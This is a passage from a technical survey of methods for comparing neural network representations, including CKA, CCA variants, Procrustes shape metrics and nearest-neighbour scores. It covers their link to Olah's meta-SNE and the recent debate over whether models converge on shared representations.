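We can also compute these tables directly from the distance matrices. In the earlier expansion of the squared distance $d_{ij}^2$, the term $\|x_i\|^2$ is the same along the whole of row $i$, and $\|x_j\|^2$ is the same down the whole of column $j$. Subtracting the mean of every row and then the mean of every column removes both terms. This leaves −2 times the centred dot products, so

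$$K = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, H D^{(2)} H, \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

where $D^{(2)}$ is the table of squared distances, $n$ is the number of inputs and multiplying by $H$ subtracts the means. Linear CKA therefore uses the same information as meta-SNE.

In the example, the squared distances are 9, 16 and 25 in $X$, and 9, 1 and 4 in $Z$. The formula gives

$$K = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 25 & -2 & -23 \\ -2 & 52 & -50 \\ -23 & -50 & 73 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 16 & -20 & 4 \\ -20 & 25 & -5 \\ 4 & -5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

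The factors of 1/9 cancel in the cosine. The products of matching entries sum to 2,169, and the two tables have lengths of 121.3 and 42, so the CKA of $X$ and $Z$ is $2169/(121.3 \times 42) \approx 0.43$. Doubling $X$ multiplies every entry of $K$ by 4, which doesn't change the direction of $K$, so $X$ and its doubled copy have a CKA of 1. In basic meta-SNE, the doubled copy was further from $X$ than $Z$ was.

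The distances in $X$ and $Z$ have a correlation of −0.5, even though a score of 0.43 could be read as moderate agreement. Linear CKA can't fall below 0, because its numerator is a sum of squares.

CKA scores are easy to turn back into a map. Once each flattened table is scaled to length 1, the distance between two of them is $\sqrt{2 - 2\,\mathrm{CKA}}$, and Olah's last step works on the scaled vectors as it does on the original ones.

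Kornblith and colleagues also tried a version that replaces the dot product with $\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma^2)$, the bell curve from t-SNE. This RBF (radial basis function) kernel is the kind of non-linear function of distance that Olah suggested in a footnote. They set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance so that the score doesn't depend on scale.

### The layer-matching test

To compare the indexes, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten 10-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, identical except for their starting weights. They used each index to find, for every layer of one network, the most similar layer in another. A match was correct if both layers were in the same position. They left out the output layer, so random guessing among the other nine would be correct about 11% of the time.

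| Similarity index | Correct layer found |
| --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without the division by size | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, best variant | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, plain average | 1.4% |

Linear regression here measures how much of one layer's variance a weighted sum of the other layer's neurons can explain. The CCA methods did little better than guessing, and plain CCA did much worse. This is probably because a layer with more neurons tends to score higher regardless of what it represents. RBF CKA reached 99.1% and 99.3% at two settings of $\sigma$, but only 80.6% at the narrowest setting.

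The index that scored 22.2% differs from linear CKA only in not correcting for scale. Olah's basic procedure doesn't correct for scale either. Kornblith and colleagues did not test Olah's measure, the gap between distance matrices, so its score is unknown, but their result is a good reason to normalise the matrices before comparing them.

CKA's advantage did not extend to every kind of network. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten Transformers trained to translate English into German, using 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words) as inputs. All the indexes did much better than guessing. PWCCA found the right layer 87% to 96% of the time and linear CKA 74% to 96%, depending on where in the layer they took the activations.

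The test also assumes that layers in the same position should be the most similar. This is reasonable for networks of identical design, but an index could pass by tracking depth alone. Kornblith and colleagues call the problem ill-defined because it is unclear which aspects of a representation an index should capture.

### Do equally good networks represent data alike?

CKA gave stronger evidence than the earlier indexes that different networks learn similar representations. Networks that differed only in their starting weights had similar representations, and wide networks were more alike than narrow ones, as Morcos and colleagues had found. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, resembled each other in their early layers but not their later ones.

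As with Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks, some of this agreement could have arisen just because the networks sorted inputs into classes. Kornblith and colleagues checked by computing CKA within each class and found a similar pattern.

The indexes disagree largely because they weight the parts of a representation differently. Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks share the directions in which their activations vary most, while the weaker directions differ. In the layer just before the output, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. CKA gives most weight to the strong directions, while plain CCA weights all directions equally. This explanation does not apply to the five groups that Morcos and colleagues found, because those networks had different learning rates as well as different starting weights.

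CKA was also useful for finding faults in a single network. Kornblith and colleagues made a network eight times deeper and found that more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one. Simple classifiers trained on each layer confirmed that accuracy stopped improving before the halfway point. The deeper network's overall accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 94.1% at the original depth.

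### Evidence of influence

Linear CKA closely resembles meta-SNE, but earlier work provides a simple explanation that doesn't require any influence from Olah's post. The papers by Li, Raghu and Kornblith and their colleagues do not cite the post. Kornblith and colleagues say they built on Laakso and Cottrell, Li and colleagues, and the CCA papers, and that RSA inspired them. Laakso and Cottrell had compared networks using the distances between representations within each network as early as 1998.

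Jason Yosinski co-wrote both *Convergent Learning* and the SVCCA paper, and Maithra Raghu co-wrote both the SVCCA and PWCCA papers. Li and colleagues thank Wendy Shang for "initial ideas".

However, Hinton, who co-authored the CKA paper, knew about meta-SNE because he had named it. He and his three co-authors all worked at Google Brain, where Olah had been an intern. Researchers may also know a blog post well without citing it. Meta-SNE could therefore have influenced CKA, but these links are not evidence that the idea for CKA came from it.

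One later group, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), does credit the post. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, they trained the same small network on MNIST several times and found that its representations were almost the same up to an isometry. In a footnote, they name Olah as the first, to their knowledge, to recognise this behaviour. Moschella repeats the credit in a doctoral thesis, *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024).

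The credit is generous, because Olah pointed out that similar networks can differ by a rotation or a reflection but did not measure how close trained networks come to this. Laakso and Cottrell had already measured how well distances agree between networks. The footnote credits Olah only with the observation and does not mention meta-SNE.

Moschella and colleagues' method is close to Olah's. They describe each input by its cosine similarity to a fixed set of "anchor" inputs, which removes the effects of rotation, reflection and rescaling. They tested it on two sets of word embeddings produced by different methods from different texts. The two vectors for the same word had an average cosine similarity of about 0.01 before the conversion and 0.86 after it, using 300 anchor words.

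They also tested an idea much like Olah's "landmarks". They trained about 2,000 models to classify scientific publications and compared each with one good reference model. The models most similar to the reference tended to be the most accurate. During training, a model's accuracy and its similarity to the reference rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.955. This average excludes models whose best validation accuracy was below 0.5, so it does not show how well the method detects a failing run.

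*Beyond Coordinate Gauge* credits a 2016 paper that matched neurons across networks as the first to ask directly whether independently trained networks learn the same representations. That paper is evidently the conference version of *Convergent Learning*, by Li and colleagues. Olah had asked much the same question in January 2015, though only in a sentence. In 2020 he and several colleagues proposed that the same features appear across independently trained networks, and they cited convergent learning as a motivation.

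## Maps of many networks and tests of the measures, 2019 to 2026

SVCCA and CKA measure the similarity of two representations at a time. From 2019, researchers applied such measures to collections of up to thousands of networks and mapped the results, with one point for each network or layer. They built on the similarity indexes, RSA and the statistics of shape.

### Two maps of the same recurrent networks

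In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied how far a task determines what happens inside a recurrent network that solves it. Recurrent networks process a sequence step by step and carry a hidden state from each step to the next. The researchers combined four network designs, two activation functions (ReLU and tanh, an S-shaped curve), three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starts, which produced 2,880 networks per task, all with low error.

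In one task, each network had to remember the latest non-zero value, +1 or −1, on each of three inputs. Each point on the map is a network, described by its hidden states on a shared set of inputs. The distance between two networks is one minus their average SVCCA correlation, and MDS places the points on a plane. Networks clustered by design and by activation function, and CKA gave similar clusters.

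Maheswaranathan and colleagues then mapped the same networks by how they compute, using each network's fixed points, the hidden states it stays in once it reaches them. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three remembered values, and unstable ones that steered it from one memory to another. The team started each network 100 times near each fixed point, recorded where it went, and compared the resulting tables of probabilities. On this map, the designs looked much more alike. The team had excluded the networks with an unusual number of fixed points, under 10% of the total, which makes the designs look a little more alike than they were.

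Olah had wanted to use a map to see whether two models with similar results work alike internally. Here the answer depended on which distance measure was used. In another task, where the network had to add up one of two noisy signals, SVCCA placed trained and untrained ReLU networks closer on average to each other than to tanh networks. A map based on SVCCA can therefore group networks more by how they are built than by what they have learned.

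### Shape metrics and the triangle inequality

Distances on a map satisfy the triangle inequality, so the direct distance from A to C is never longer than a detour through B. One minus a correlation can violate this inequality. For three vectors at angles of 0, 30 and 60 degrees, one minus the cosine is 0.13 for each neighbouring pair but 0.5 for the outer pair, almost twice the length of the detour. The angles themselves satisfy the inequality, because the two 30-degree angles between neighbours add up to the 60 degrees between the outer pair.

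Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) found in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that such violations occur in practice. They sampled 100,000 pairs of networks from NAS-Bench-101, a database of 423,624 network designs. When the distance was one minus the average canonical correlation, about 10% of the pairs were involved in at least one violation. Of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions, 17 were involved in at least one.

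Their remedy comes from the statistics of shape. Centre both representations, rotate or reflect one until it matches the other as closely as possible, and measure what is left:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q}\ \|X - YQ\|,$$

where $Q$ is any rotation or reflection. This is the Procrustes distance. An angular version also ignores overall scale:

$$\theta(X,Y) = \min_{Q}\ \arccos \frac{\langle X,\, YQ\rangle}{\|X\|\,\|Y\|}.$$

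Both obey the triangle inequality. If $Q$ may only reorder neurons, the distance becomes stricter. Rescaling each representation first, so that all its directions vary equally, turns the distance into a form of CCA. The looser versions need more inputs to give a stable result.

In the earlier three-input example, $X$ and $Z$ are 54 degrees apart, while $X$ is 0 degrees from both its rotated copy and its doubled copy. Olah's gap between distance matrices also obeys the triangle inequality, because it is a straight-line distance between vectors.

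Williams and colleagues mapped 2,000 of the NAS-Bench-101 networks at five layers each, with each point representing one layer of one network. They first used MDS to place the points in about 20 dimensions, because going straight to two, as the 2019 maps had, distorted the distances badly. With about 20 dimensions, 95% of the distances were within roughly 10% of their true values. They then rotated the five layers' point clouds to align them and used PCA to draw a flat view, which can make distant points look close but never makes close points look distant.

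Networks that were close together in the middle layer tended to be close in the other four. A network's position, even in the first layer, also predicted its test accuracy moderately well. This is surprising because the first layer has the same design in every network, so only training can have made it differ between them. But Williams and colleagues warn that the geometry of a representation may be only loosely related to the algorithm a network carries out.

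### A network as a path

In *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*, Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022) drew each layer as a point and joined the points of each network with a line. The line starts at the raw pixels and runs toward the correct labels, which they treated as a representation in which all images of a class have the same vector.

Their main distance is Angular CKA, which Williams and colleagues had introduced:

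$$d(X,Y) = \arccos\big(\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)\big).$$

Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centred Gram matrices, so this distance is the angle. It runs from 0 to 90 degrees and obeys the triangle inequality. $X$ and $Z$ have a CKA of 0.43, so they are about 65 degrees apart. Gram matrices scaled to length 1 lie on a sphere, so the shortest route from pixels to labels is an arc, which one can calculate and compare with the network's actual route.

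Lange and colleagues used MDS to place the layers of a 14-layer image classifier in 15 dimensions, and PCA to flatten the result. The path from layer to layer turned nearly 90 degrees at each step, and only the later layers moved towards the labels. Across several network designs, a block of layers that moved 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) towards the labels also moved about 0.3 radians sideways.

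The paths were slightly straighter before training and turned more sharply as it went on, so the right angles probably don't arise only because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. Lange and colleagues suggest that a layer has too few adjustable weights to move the representation in whatever direction is needed. They also doubt that their distances measure how hard it is to compute one representation from another. If the distances don't measure this, a long step on the map doesn't necessarily mean that a layer does much computation.

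### A map built from shared neighbours

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data, and even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their evidence includes a map of 78 vision models with different designs, training objectives and datasets.

The distance uses only each input's nearest neighbours. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the share of an image's $k$ nearest neighbours that two models have in common, averaged over all images. In the three-input example with $k=1$, the nearest neighbours of inputs 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 1 and 1 in $X$, but 3, 3 and 1 in $Z$. They agree only for input 3, so the score is 1/3. Comparing $X$ with its doubled copy gives a score of 1, because scale does not affect which inputs are nearest.

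Huh and colleagues computed the scores on photographs of places and used $-\log(\text{score})$ as the distance. This distance can violate the triangle inequality, because two models with no neighbours in common are infinitely far apart even if each shares half its neighbours with a third. They drew the map with UMAP, which, like t-SNE, mainly preserves near neighbours. The models that did well on a wide set of visual tasks lay close together, and the weaker ones were scattered. The size of a cluster on such a map is poor evidence of how similar its models are, but they also averaged the scores directly within groups of similar ability and found the same pattern.

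Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models images and the language models the captions. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. They leave open whether that score reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences left to explain.

### Maps of outputs

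The largest of these maps uses no hidden layers at all. Oyama and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, took 10,000 short texts and recorded how probable each of 1,018 language models found each text. Model $i$ becomes the vector

$$\ell_i = \big(\log p_i(x_1), \ldots, \log p_i(x_N)\big).$$

Subtract each model's mean, then each text's mean, and call the result $q_i$. If the models predict the texts reasonably well, then

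$$\|q_i - q_j\|^2 / N \approx 2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i, p_j),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the quantity that t-SNE minimises. Here it measures how many extra bits it takes to encode one model's text with the other model's probabilities. The basic version of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model differs from its own chat version by 0.36 bits per byte, and from a chat model by Mistral, another company, by 1.36. Few distances between hidden layers have units as clear as these.

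Oyama and colleagues drew the map with t-SNE. Models from the same family clustered together, and models for writing code occupied a compact region. The coordinates predicted a model's average score on six benchmarks with a correlation of 0.976, though near-copies of a model in both the training and test sets may have made this easier. The main map uses $\ell_i$ rather than $q_i$, so positions on it also reflect the overall probability a model assigns to the texts. This favours models trained on the collection the texts came from. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) extends the map to models at successive stages of training and to compressed copies of models.

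Like the map Erhan and colleagues drew in 2010, these maps do not require matching neurons, but they cannot show differences between hidden layers. They can include language models of any design.

### When the measures disagree

A map of hidden layers depends on the distance used to compare them. In *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) showed how much this choice matters. They argue that a good measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do and insensitive to changes that don't.

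Their opening test compared copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random initialization. PWCCA placed layer 7 of one copy further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own network, so random variation would hide the order of the layers on a PWCCA map. CKA passed this test, and Procrustes distance did moderately well.

CKA did worst in the next test. Ding and colleagues took BERT's last layer and deleted its principal components, starting with the weakest. For each measure, they noted when the distance between the damaged layer and the original first exceeded the distance between the last layers of two BERTs trained from different random starts. To check how much information was lost, they trained a simple classifier on the layer to tell positive from negative film reviews. It scored 80% on the intact layer, where guessing would score 50%.

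| Measure | Components deleted before it detects the damage | Classifier accuracy by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |

On a CKA map, a layer that had lost more than half of its useful accuracy could still appear next to the intact one. The defence of CKA is that it should focus on the strong directions, because Kornblith and colleagues had found that networks trained from different starting points share them. That is a good reason to use CKA to find layers with the same role, but not to check whether two layers hold the same information.

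Ding and colleagues then used 30,480 examples to test how well each distance tracked differences in performance. Procrustes did consistently well, but on one set of models no measure predicted accuracy on unfamiliar data better than chance. In their survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommend CKA for comparisons across designs, CCA for closely related representations, and nearest neighbours for local similarities in meaning.

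Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, built a much broader benchmark, with 24 measures, 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Since nobody knows the true similarity of two representations, they set six tests in which there is good reason to expect a particular answer:

- Two tests check whether distance tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. They use ten models per dataset that differ only in their random start.
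- Three tests use groups of five models each, trained with different shares of random labels, with different amounts of artificially altered data, or with hints in the data that give away the answer more or less reliably. Models should be more similar within a group than across groups.
- The last test checks that layers further apart in a network are also less similar.

These expectations can fail too. Two models with the same underlying representations may give different answers because their output layers differ. The tests are still useful to someone making a map, who can choose the one closest to the map's purpose. A map meant to reveal which models rely on hints needs a distance that can separate the hint groups, regardless of how it scores on layer order. One of the 24 measures computes the size of the difference between two tables of pairwise similarities, which is very close to Olah's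 gap. Klabunde and colleagues trace this measure to a 2018 paper by Yin and Shen.

### Similarity by chance

Interpreting a similarity score also requires knowing what unrelated representations would score by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that unrelated representations can have a high CKA if their layers are wide. With $d$ neurons and $n$ inputs, the chance level grows roughly in proportion to $d/n$. Depth can also raise the reported score, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, and deeper models have more pairs of layers that could match by chance.

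Layer width can also distort a meta-SNE map. If a layer's $d$ neurons vary independently, each following a bell curve, the distances between inputs differ from their mean by about $1/\sqrt{2d}$ of the mean, which is 6% for 128 neurons but only 1.6% for 2,048. After each list of distances is divided by its mean, two unrelated layers of 2,048 neurons are therefore about four times as close to each other as two unrelated layers of 128. Real neurons are not independent, so the effect is weaker in practice. Correlating the lists, as Laakso and Cottrell did, removes this bias.

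Gröger and colleagues correct for chance by shuffling the order of the inputs in one model, as the Mantel test does, and recomputing the score many times. If $\tau$ is the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, a score $s$ with a maximum of 1 becomes

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

When the score is the best match over all layers, they shuffle first and then repeat the search for the best match, so that the correction also accounts for the effect of the search.

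They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the similarity score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes, but stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but found little evidence that they increasingly agree on the distances. The chance level for nearest neighbours is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 with the 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs they used. The score of 0.16 that puzzled Huh and colleagues is therefore well above chance, though far from full agreement.

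Shuffling corrects for chance agreement between networks, but not for agreement that comes from a shared design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.612 between trained language models and 0.864 between untrained ones. Untrained networks of similar design process the same inputs in similar ways. Shuffling destroys that agreement along with any agreement that comes from learning, so a high score after correction can come from either.

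### Are models converging?

Within months, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) criticized the correction in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They found that applying it to a best match over layers can remove a real trend. For one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and CKA into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, CKA still rose with model size after correction. They conclude that convergence of the overall geometry remains an open question.

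Shi and colleagues explain much of the dispute by ranking the measures according to how much agreement each requires. If two models have the same distances, they also have the same order of distances, and if they have the same order, they have the same neighbours, but neither implication holds in reverse. Olah's gap is at the strict end, because it is zero only if every distance matches. Two models can therefore be far apart on a meta-SNE map and close together on a map of shared neighbours without either map being wrong. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that models with different widths and training objectives generally cannot agree on exact distances. If so, they would not all reach one point on a basic meta-SNE map, however much they converged.

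Neighbour scores also depend on the sample. Koepke and colleagues had found that they fall sharply on larger sets of inputs. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop to the ten nearest neighbours lying closer to each input in a larger set, which makes the score measure similarity at a finer scale. In several of their tests, the scores were nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew with the number of inputs. Maps based on neighbours are therefore comparable only if they use the same share of the inputs as neighbours.

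*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes the pattern of relations between inputs from the exact distances between them. It uses spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs, to argue for wider agreement on that pattern. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little to the evidence from neighbours.

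*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend Huh and colleagues found continues in newer models. More capable language models have representations more similar to those of vision models, provided the captions are clean and informative. Even so, a language model and a vision model remain much less alike than two models of the same kind.

### Landmarks for a map

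Baselines like these can be plotted on the map. A copy of a representation with its inputs shuffled shows how far apart two unrelated representations of that width would lie. An untrained network shows how much closeness comes from design alone. If two trained networks are no closer to each other than to their untrained versions, their closeness is little evidence of what they have learned. These comparisons should use the original distances, since t-SNE can hide outliers.
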